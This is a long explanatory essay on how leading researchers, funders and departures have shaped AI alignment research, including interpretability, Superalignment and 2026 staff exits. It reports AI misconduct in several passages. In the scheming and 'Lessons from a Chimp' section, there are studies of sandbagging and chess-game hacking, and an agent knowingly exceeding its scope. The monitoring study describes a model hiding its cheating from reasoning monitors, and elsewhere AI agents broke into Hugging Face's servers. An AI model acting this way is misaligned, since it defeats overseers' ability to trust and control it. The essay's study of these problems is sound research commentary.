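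Companies also decide what their researchers may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff formed an "enormous apparatus" for reviewing papers and blog posts. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and few were about whether it was right. The employee said this affected which projects people took on, because they didn't want to put time into work they might not be able to publish. This is one anonymous account, and it describes the influence of company departments more than of any individual.

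### From Chris Olah's early work to a field

Individuals influenced mechanistic interpretability through several of these routes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people have been trying to find out what neural networks learn since at least the 1980s. By 2014, researchers could produce images of what different layers of an image-recognition network responded to.

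In 2017, Olah and his co-authors began publishing studies in the online journal *Distill* arguing that networks contain features that people can recognise. In 2020, at OpenAI, they described networks as features connected by understandable algorithms, which they called circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe report in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's decision, and many researchers had begun to distrust them.

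Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, which Olah co-founded, and switched from images to language models. Newcomers followed, many of whom came from outside machine learning and worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. MATS became an important way into the field, and philanthropic funders gave millions of dollars in grants. Until mid-2023, most of the work appeared on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing it, in case it helped companies build more powerful AI. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

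Anthropic's influence was especially clear after it published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023. At any moment, part of a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, *x*, in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rebuilds *x* from a few entries in a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry will stand for one concept. In its basic form, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

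‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, and each f is how much of one dictionary entry is used. The first part penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using too many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone, including work from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Whether Anthropic made it popular

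Hendrycks made his charge against Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. In that essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the attention mechanistic interpretability receives should depend on its track record. A month earlier, Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay that called for more of this research and credited Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open the black box.

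Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the goal is achievable. A leading model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, take up terabytes. The two argue that nobody could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough to grasp without losing the rare cases that often matter most for safety. They also list methods that disappointed. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

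The list is less damaging than it looks because it includes saliency maps, a method Olah had wanted to distinguish his work from. Hendrycks also works on a rival approach, representation engineering, which studies patterns spread across many neurons. The essay contains no evidence about why researchers chose interpretability. Its reasoning seems to be that the results were poor, so something else must have kept people interested.

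According to the essay, mathematically inclined researchers are drawn to complete, mechanistic explanations. If so, many of them would have liked the approach regardless of who ran Anthropic.

Defenders of interpretability research have mostly responded to the claim that its goal is impossible. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a Stanford researcher, argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. It responds to sceptics in general and does not address Anthropic's influence.

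Saphra and Wiegreffe partly support Hendrycks on that point. They describe the pull of students and grants, and say that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the rest of the field. They expected that if the alignment community lost interest, some people and funding would leave but other people would carry on.

### Google DeepMind's partial retreat

Poor results made a large difference to research at Google DeepMind, which suggests that enthusiasm at Anthropic was not all that kept the field going. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. At the start of December, Nanda's team announced that over the past year it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal.

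In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains that it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's internal state with a given number of dictionary entries. The scores improved, but the researchers could not say what a better score meant. Results on practical tasks were mostly disappointing. For instance, the team had predicted that detectors built from sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, which proved largely false. Lindsey's team had needed only the difference between the model's internal states on one pair of contrasting prompts.

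Nanda's team now tries simple methods first and tests its ideas on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a longer-term safety goal. In one example, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. Nanda (2025) argued for this approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

This history partly supports each side. The team spent much of a year on a method that Anthropic had made popular, and says it learned little in the first six months about whether the method would achieve what they hoped. But it then changed course because of its own results, in the same year that Amodei called for more of this research. Its members also thank Rohin Shah, a colleague, for "being right about many of these points well before we were", so one person's dissent may have helped. DeepMind's researchers do not depend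 on grants, so their example doesn't show what a non-profit would have done.

DeepMind only partly retreated from reverse-engineering, which it still regards as one approach worth trying. In the same month, it released what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls the largest open set of interpretability tools so far.

Others kept the original goal. Days after DeepMind's announcement, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team defended it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The researcher argued that future AI may look very different from current models, and that a method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works. The researcher also cited progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. With the method in OpenAI's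 *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), researchers explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, OpenAI trained new models to be easier to interpret, which is a different task from explaining an existing model.

By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had described six approaches within the field, including the pragmatic and ambitious ones. Others include studying how models change during training and using AI to automate the research. Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that ordinary testing misses.

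The field has also spread well beyond Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has about thirty authors from nearly twenty institutions, and only three of them listed Anthropic as their affiliation. Anthropic's leaders probably did much to help the field grow, but it would probably now survive if they lost interest.

### Whether technology sets the direction

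Another explanation is that researchers follow the technology and that leaders matter less than they appear to. The decline of abstract alignment theory is the best example. According to one reply to *PSA*, people assumed about five years earlier that human-level AI would require fundamental insights into intelligence, which might also have shown how to steer it. Companies instead advanced mainly through more data, more computing power, and trial and error, and it became hard to see how general theories of intelligence applied to language models. On this view, abstract theory would have declined no matter who led it.

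Technology also shaped interpretability research. Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic switched to language models in 2021, around the same time as many other researchers. People had speculated for years that models might behave differently when they recognised a test, but Nanda's team reports little sign of this before 2025. Nobody could have studied it in a real model much earlier, even at the urging of a persuasive leader.

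But many theorists had long expected language models to reach human-level AI, according to another person who replied to *PSA* to defend the Alignment Research Center. This person says the Center intends its methods for exactly these systems, but accepts that incremental work looks more attractive as AI improves, because current problems come to resemble the long-term ones researchers worry about.

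Commenting on DeepMind's announcement, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo blamed the move away from fundamental questions on his generation's learned habit of asking which project would have the most impact within ten years. Newton and Darwin could not have answered that question in advance. Ngo linked the habit to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. If Ngo is right, more people might have stayed with fundamental questions had the field's leaders and funders reasoned differently, even with the same technology.

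New technology explains well why many organisations moved away from theory at the same time, but it explains less well what they moved to. In late 2025, interpretability researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued for different goals within the same week, though both groups had access to advanced language models. The technology made both approaches possible, but people still had to choose between them.

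### Whether someone else would have had the idea

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries are normally made by two or more people independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, 179 with two discoverers and the rest with more. If two people reach a result separately, it would have been found even if one of them had not worked on it, so these cases offer a way to examine how much a field depends on individual researchers.

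Merton found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, meaning that somebody else also made each one independently. But it took many other people to match what Kelvin did alone, so Merton did not conclude that great scientists are unimportant.

Applying this to an idea means looking for someone who reached it independently. The time between the two discoveries suggests how much longer the field would have waited without the first. It also matters whether the second version would have persuaded as many people to work on the idea. The lack of a second discoverer is only weak evidence that the idea depended on one person, because researchers often drop an idea when someone else publishes it first.

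Sparse autoencoders for language models were nearly a multiple discovery. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, released a paper on them in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's, so the method would have appeared that year even without Anthropic's paper. But the two groups were not fully independent, because Anthropic's researchers had suggested in 2022 looking for the kind of dictionary these autoencoders learn. Both groups also drew on much older work on sparse coding, which Barez and colleagues trace to the 1990s.

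The evidence for Olah's influence is more mixed for his wider programme. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a separate community of language researchers who were linking individual neurons to sentiment by 2017 and started a popular interpretability workshop in 2018. By 2020, researchers had used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see what changes, though Nanda later credited the technique to a 2022 paper. So people would very likely be studying the insides of language models today even without Olah. But Saphra and Wiegreffe consider his approach new in image recognition, and Anthropic's work on how pairs of attention heads interact went beyond earlier studies of single heads.

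The other community had no comparable plan to prevent an AI catastrophe by reading models' internal computations, and it did not train alignment researchers to carry one out. Without Olah and Anthropic, many of the same methods would probably exist, but far fewer alignment researchers would have spent those years on them. Merton's test is less informative about a research agenda than about a discovery, because an agenda also needs people who believe in it and someone to pay them.

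### Scheming and the apes that learned to sign

When a few people set a research agenda, they may also produce most of the evidence for it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) raise this worry about research on scheming, where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They work in AI safety themselves, at the UK's AI Security Institute. They write that claims about scheming come mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that expects very powerful AI soon, and that this creates a risk of groupthink.

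They compare this with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such stories without checking how often apt combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had begun as an enthusiast, then recorded his own chimpanzee's sessions and analysed them systematically. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs. Funders withdrew after he published, so one insider's work changed the direction of the field.

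Summerfield and colleagues criticize the scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking proper controls, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. In one study, researchers instructed or trained models to do badly on certain questions and then warned that models might hide their abilities, but the models may have just been following instructions. In another, researchers reported that AI systems had hacked a chess game, but their definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

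These examples are convincing, but the claim about overlapping authors has less support. Summerfield and colleagues do not count the shared authors, though they could easily have done so from the names on the papers. If the overlap is real, agreement among several papers is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people may have made the same questionable choices in each.

A researcher who worked on four of the criticised papers accepted much of the case for better controls. They said they had played a large enough part in starting this line of research to share responsibility if it was bad. They defended anecdotes as proof that a behaviour can happen. They also argued that controls matter less when the aim is to disprove a claim that a model always follows its rules, since one counterexample is enough. They rejected the criticism of words like "pretending", which they consider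 the most accurate description of the models' behaviour.

Some of the newer evidence comes from real incidents. In September 2026, Axios reported on a hack involving AI agents that led OpenAI to slow its most advanced training. Investigators who read one agent's reasoning found that it had recognised the exploit as outside the intended scope and continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. The excerpt shows an agent knowingly exceeding its limits but not hiding it, so it is evidence for only part of what researchers mean by scheming.

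## What happened when leading researchers left alignment teams

Leading alignment researchers who leave a team usually keep working, often on the same questions at another organisation, so work on a team's agenda can continue elsewhere in the field even if the team drops it.

### What other sciences would predict

Studies of researchers' deaths and dismissals suggest that after a leader leaves, close collaborators will do less good work for years, established outsiders will bring in different ideas, and students who relied on the leader will have worse careers.

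The prediction about outsiders is the least likely to hold in alignment research. In biomedicine, outsiders moved in after the star had stopped publishing for good. Someone who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic may keep publishing, and outsiders deterred by that person's eminence would then still have reason to stay away. A company also decides who inherits a team and can close it, whereas nobody appoints a new leader for a biomedical subfield. Azoulay and colleagues suggested that insiders would be favoured in fields that need expensive, specialised equipment. Unreleased models are equipment of that kind, and outsiders without access can't experiment on them.

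A departing leader's collaborators could do better or worse than the co-authors of a scientist who died. Those who follow the leader to a new employer keep the partnership, like the inventors who moved together after a bankruptcy. Those who stay can still talk to the leader, but confidentiality rules will usually stop them from discussing unpublished work. A leader's move to a competitor may therefore deprive a research team of the ideas that matter most to it almost as completely as a death would.

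The closest comparison for how these departures affect newcomers is Gofman and Jin's study of AI professors who left universities for companies, because those professors also chose to leave and kept working. The harm appeared among students who graduated four to six years after the professors left. Alignment fellowships last months, so any harm should appear sooner. It may also be smaller, since a fellow can apply to work with the departed researcher at the new organisation.

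A leader's departure should change the team a lot but the field only a little, as long as the new employer lets the leader continue their research. Four departures since 2020 offer a rough check on this.

### The researchers who founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with colleagues the following year. According to ABC15, the founders cited concerns about governance. Chris Olah, who led the interpretability work, joined them. In a forum comment, Howie Lempel lists others who moved to Anthropic, including the policy director Jack Clark, Amanda Askell and Benjamin Mann. Paul Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time to found the Alignment Research Center.

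OpenAI hired Jan Leike from DeepMind to lead its alignment team. He already knew the company's agenda, having written *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with Christiano, Amodei and three others in 2017. In their method, a person watches pairs of short clips of an AI system's behavior and picks the better clip in each pair. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to score well with that model. With about 900 choices, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

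Papers published after the split show that both companies continued this agenda. In March 2022 OpenAI published its work on InstructGPT, which applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Leike co-wrote the paper, as did Christiano and Askell, who had done their part before leaving. In April Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which used much the same method.

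Some of that similarity came from work the two groups had done together, and they later diverged. In December 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model, rather than people, judges which answers are harmful, using written principles. Still, OpenAI was leading the same line of work just over a year after it lost several of the people who had developed its approach to alignment. It did this partly by hiring one of their co-authors, so its success is weak evidence that just anyone could have taken over.

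Interpretability research moved more completely when Olah left OpenAI for Anthropic. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2023 with a study that used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in a smaller model. Two of Olah's former co-authors, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, had stayed at OpenAI and contributed to the study.

The split probably increased the number of people doing alignment research, because OpenAI replaced the researchers who left while Anthropic created new jobs. Besides Leike, Lempel names Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo as people concerned about alignment whom OpenAI hired afterwards. People entering the field also gained a second large employer. But the split created another company racing to build powerful AI, and some of today's critics would say that this harm outweighs the benefits.

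### The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The company gave the team four years to work out how to align AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then.

The team reported its first results that December, in a paper describing what Silicon UK calls a method that might let humans supervise superintelligent models. Since no such models existed, the researchers used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained a large model on the small one's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of the large model's ability came through:

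share of the gap recovered = (P_trained − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

P_weak is the small model's score, P_trained is the large model's score after learning from it, and P_strong is the large model's score after learning from correct answers. If these were 60, 75 and 80 percent, the large model would have recovered three quarters of the gap between P_weak and P_strong. With the team's best method, GPT-4 learned from a model about as capable as GPT-2 and performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which answers people would prefer.

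The team lasted less than a year. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two of the paper's authors, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, resigned in May, and Leike followed immediately. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* also lists Cullen O'Keefe, Kokotajlo and William Saunders among those who had left since November 2023.

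OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over alignment research, but in August he also left for Anthropic. That month Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained. By this estimate, which comes from a critic and covers more than alignment, the company had lost nearly half of these staff in a few months.

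Leike took his part of the agenda to Anthropic, which Fortune (2024) called the main beneficiary of such moves. When he arrived, he announced that his new team would work on supervising AI when people can't check its answers, learning from weak supervisors, and automating alignment research. Collin Burns, the lead author of the 2023 paper, also moved to Anthropic.

In June 2025 both contributed to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a paper on how to train a model when no person can provide reliable answers. The researchers searched for a set of answers that were consistent with one another according to the model, then trained the model on them. On several standard tests, this worked about as well as training on correct answers. The experiment differs from the 2023 one but addresses the same problem.

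Part of the agenda also survived at OpenAI. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had worked on the 2023 paper, stayed. In March 2025 they and their colleagues published a study of models that write out their reasoning before acting. They found that GPT-4o could read this reasoning and catch a more capable model cheating. A weaker system again supervised a stronger one, though the aim was to detect bad behaviour instead of training a model to behave well. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

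Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that says all its research is about building safe superintelligent AI. It had published almost no research by the end of 2025, so it is not possible to tell from published papers whether he continued any of the team's work there.

Newcomers could still work on the agenda after it moved to Anthropic. Superalignment had offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, including graduate students, five months before it closed. In late 2024 Anthropic announced a fellowship for people new to safety research, with Leike and Burns among the possible mentors.

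Leike gave the decline of this work at OpenAI as his reason for resigning. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. If he was right, the team would probably have shrunk or changed course even if he had stayed.

### The Alignment Research Center after Paul Christiano

Christiano took up his post in the US government in April 2024. The Alignment Research Center kept working on his idea, and Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, now leads the center.

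The Center wants to analyse a model's internal computations to predict what it will do, including behaviour too rare to show up in testing. A full mathematical proof would be far too hard, so the researchers look for estimates that work like a proof but can be wrong. They start by assuming that different parts of a calculation are unrelated, then correct the estimate whenever they find a connection.

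Mathematicians reason about prime numbers in a similar way. A random number with a thousand digits has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being prime. If the number is odd, the chance doubles, because even numbers of that size are never prime. The estimate has improved, even though nobody has proved whether the number is prime.

In October 2024, six months after Christiano's appointment, Gabriel Wu and Hilton published *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outcomes in Language Models*. They tested several methods on small models, using outcomes too unlikely to appear in an ordinary sample. Searching for inputs likely to produce the outcome worked best. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which is closer to what the Center hopes will eventually work, did less well but still beat simple sampling.

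Christiano's name is not on that paper, but it is on two others that the Center released the same autumn. A departed leader's name can stay on new work for some time, so counting papers in the first year after an exit would make the loss look smaller than it was.

In June 2026 the Center was still pursuing Christiano's idea, according to *PSA*. One commenter on the post explained that the Center's methods should work whether or not a model is "truly in its heart aligned". A model with terrible goals would be acceptable as long as it never acted on them and followed its specification.

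Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of an agenda continuing without its leader. The Center's direction depends heavily on Christiano's past work, but evidently much less on his presence. The Center has spent more than two years on an idea he chose, and it might never have existed without him. With an estimated four staff in 2025, the group can train few newcomers, so losing one more senior researcher could do more damage than losing Christiano did.

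### OpenAI merges safety with research

Johannes Heidecke's departure from OpenAI in July 2026 tested the company's dependence on a manager, since he ran a large organisation and was not widely known for a research agenda of his own. He joined in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. His responsibilities included alignment, tests for dangerous abilities, and reward systems that score a model's answers against written rules. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

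OpenAI explains the merger by saying that people need to understand what models can do before they can make good safety decisions, and need to understand the safety consequences to make good research decisions. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, also said that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety". Glaese is herself an alignment researcher. At DeepMind, she was lead author on a 2022 paper about Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback and a set of rules.

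The merger is harder to welcome because it follows a series of departures and closures since 2024, listed by Gizmodo, including the disbanding of the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned shortly before Heidecke left. Gizmodo's generous interpretation is that a young industry is still working out where safety checks belong. It also considers whether OpenAI was removing obstacles to faster releases, but found no direct evidence for this.

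Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In August OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* cites a Financial Times report that the repeated reorganisations had frustrated staff.

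The safety staff still had some influence after the merger. In September OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. That is evidence of influence over releases, but it is too soon to judge which research questions the teams will pursue. Among life scientists, the effect of losing a star researcher took three or four years to become statistically significant.

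### The exits of September and October 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was the most famous of the autumn, but it had little to do with the direction of alignment research. He had not set an alignment agenda. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and he said he was leaving the industry. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he quit two months before his company shares would have vested. According to Fortune (2026), people viewed his post more than 150 million times within days. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

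Coxon's influence was on public opinion. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk, though company executives added to it by calling for a slowdown at about the same time. That attention may eventually change what governments and donors fund, and so affect alignment research indirectly.

Joe Benton's quieter exit two weeks earlier is a better example of work moving with a person. He left Anthropic's safety team and took his experience to METR, which independently evaluates advanced models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the public can't respond to dangers only the companies can see.

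OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which became public on 1 October, matters more for research. The company said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", without giving details, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) also gives the researchers' account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and Balesni believes OpenAI put its corporate interests first.

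Outsiders can't tell which account is right, since neither the material nor the investigation is public. The researchers could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule, and a company could enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient.

Korbak and Balesni had helped to set an agenda, and were listed first on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). The paper argues that developers should preserve the ability to read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions, because some training methods could destroy that ability. Its roughly forty other authors came from many organisations and included Wang, Chen at OpenAI, Benton and Yoshua Bengio. Because its support is this broad, the agenda will almost certainly survive the dismissals, although its supporters at OpenAI may have less say.

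The dismissals could still affect people who were not close to the three researchers. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, covered by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to, an effect that a scientist's death does not have. If they are right, researchers may avoid projects that require contact with outside evaluators, which would change the research agenda even if no one else left.

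According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's work influenced what the public learned about OpenAI's models, but there is little sign that it influenced which questions other researchers studied.

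### Teams closed more often than agendas ended

| Departure | Destination | Successor | What became of the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2020–21 | Anthropic | Leike, from DeepMind | Training on human feedback continued at OpenAI and also moved to Anthropic; interpretability mostly moved |
| Leike and Sutskever, 2024 | Anthropic; Safe Superintelligence | Schulman, who left within months | Leike's part moved; a smaller part continued at OpenAI, where staff numbers shrank |
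| Christiano, 2024 | US government | Hilton | Continued with a very small staff |
| Heidecke, July 2026 | Not known | Jain (interim), under Glaese | Safety work continued in a new structure; too early to judge the research |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, autumn 2026 | Not known | Not known | Continues elsewhere; too early to judge at OpenAI |

None of these agendas ended, even though OpenAI closed the Superalignment team and later Mission Alignment and Preparedness. This fits the expectation that a departure changes a team more than the field. Collaborators seem to have done reasonably well when they could follow the leader or join another group, though nobody has compared how their output changed after the departure with how similar researchers' output changed over the same period.

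However, the record has a survivorship bias. People remember Superalignment because its leaders were famous and other organisations wanted them. If a little-known researcher leaves and a promising line of work stops, there may be no news story or later paper.

These cases also cannot show what the departures caused. Most of these people left or lost their jobs during disputes over how their employer should work, and those disputes could have changed the research even if nobody had left. The possible causes overlap in time, too. OpenAI's leadership crisis came six months before Superalignment closed, and by then ChatGPT had turned OpenAI from a research laboratory into a company with a hugely popular product.

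A difference-in-differences comparison would not solve this, because the departures affected every company. In a field this small, people who leave one group tend to join another. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each had 20 alignment researchers and 10 moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, leaving OpenAI with 10 and Anthropic with 30. Using Anthropic as the comparison group gives (10 − 20) − (30 − 20) = −20, an apparent loss of 20 researchers, although OpenAI lost only 10 and the field lost none.

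There are also too few cases to support a conclusion. If each agenda had an even chance of surviving for two years, whatever its leader did, all four would survive about 6 percent of the time, so even a perfect record would fall short of the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. The real cases provide less evidence than four independent ones would, since three began at OpenAI and involved some of the same people.

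Researchers could still collect better data by following everyone who had co-written papers with a departing leader and comparing their topics with those of similar people on teams that kept their leader. This would show whether the people left behind changed direction, although the timing of departures would not be random.

### Whether safety researchers should leave

In October 2026 Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a letter in Transformer asking people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio (2026) argues that the companies' safety efforts do too little to slow a dangerous race, partly because they can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship. He rejects the argument that one company or country must win the race because it alone can be trusted.

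Bengio also offers an alternative. LawZero, his non-profit in Montreal, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He says it lacks time and people. He is therefore recruiting as well as giving moral advice, which gives him a stake in the answer, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

Bengio accepts that staff have real reasons to stay, above all far more information and resources than outsiders have. Others had already argued for working inside AI companies. In 2025, Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thought this might be the most useful thing he could do for safety, though he was unsure. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has argued that a safety-minded company can develop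 cheap protective measures that its competitors might copy. He thinks that if Anthropic withdrew from the race, competitors who don't take the risks seriously would be delighted and would find it easier to hire.

Some people share the fear but stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade, but did not resign with him. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because carrying on could make them party to enormous harm, but less conscientious people might replace them if they stopped.

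The earlier departures partly support both sides. OpenAI replaced Amodei's group with a capable alignment lead, so the people who fill vacancies are not always careless. But Kokotajlo estimated that by 2024 OpenAI had lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of human-level AI, so a large exodus can leave a gap for some time. Whether researchers can continue their work outside the company also depends on their research agenda. The Alignment Research Center could test its theory on small models, and METR can investigate an incident if a company gives it access. Someone who studies how an unreleased model behaves during training would have to give up most of that work after leaving, unless the company gave them access.

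## When concentration speeds research and when it makes it fragile

A field suffers most from losing a leading researcher when nobody else could have done that person's work. If this is common in alignment research, the field should give its few best people whatever they need, and hiring hundreds of other researchers would not help much. Nate Soares has argued for much of this view.

### Whether alignment researchers stack

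Soares argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many of them could not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a newcomer who is good enough to lead research almost always sets off in a new direction. Yudkowsky and Christiano have separate research programmes, and neither speeds up the other. Soares thinks assistants and good support staff might double the speed of a research leader's work, but a second leader rarely joins in. He tried several times to get people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, and failed.

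He doesn't think anyone is doing anything wrong. There are many possible approaches, researchers need an intuition to guide them, and few share the same intuition. But he worries about how long this takes. If every approach would succeed after exactly 30 years of work, the field would have to wait 30 years from the day the first person started, however many others joined.

That example depends on the word "exactly". If nobody knows how long an approach will take, trying more of them helps because only one has to succeed. Suppose each takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to succeed in any year. With *n* independent approaches, the average wait for the first success is 30/*n* years, or six years with five approaches. But if every approach needs at least 20 years of groundwork and then another ten on average, the wait is 20 + 10/*n* years, which is 22 years with five approaches and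 never less than 20. Soares accepts that extra approaches shorten the wait a little, so the disagreement is about how much of the work has to happen in sequence.

Pursuing several approaches in parallel also raises the chance that at least one works. If ten independent approaches each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. But approaches from one small community are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all ten rest on a false assumption and will fail, and that otherwise each has an independent 20 percent chance of success. Each approach still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 45 percent.

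Incentives may also explain some of what Soares observed. One person who replied to him said that academics have to build on earlier work to get published, while alignment forums reward people for reinventing ideas in their own terms. Another argued that even failed approaches save time for later researchers, who can read about what went wrong.

Soares's argument is most convincing for theory. Many people can test current models' behavior in parallel, and one team can use another's results even if they disagree about the long-term problem. Christiano, Leike and Amodei have all led research groups, yet they developed training on human feedback together, and teams at two companies then extended it. Soares could answer that this work leaves the hardest part of alignment unsolved. In that case, he and his critics disagree more about what the field needs to find out than about whether researchers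 can work together.

### What the first of a hundred researchers is worth

An invented example shows how much could depend on one person. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, ranked by contribution, and the researcher at rank *r* contributes in proportion to r^(−2/3). The second researcher then contributes 63 percent as much as the first, and the hundredth about 5 percent. In a more equal field, where contributions follow r^(−1/3), the figures are 79 and 22 percent.

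| | Unequal field, r^(−2/3) | More equal field, r^(−1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher's share of the total | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Top five researchers' share | 24.8% | 11.8% |
| Loss if nobody replaces the first | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Loss if the second takes over completely and drops their own work | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Loss if everyone moves up one rank | 0.4% | 0.7% |

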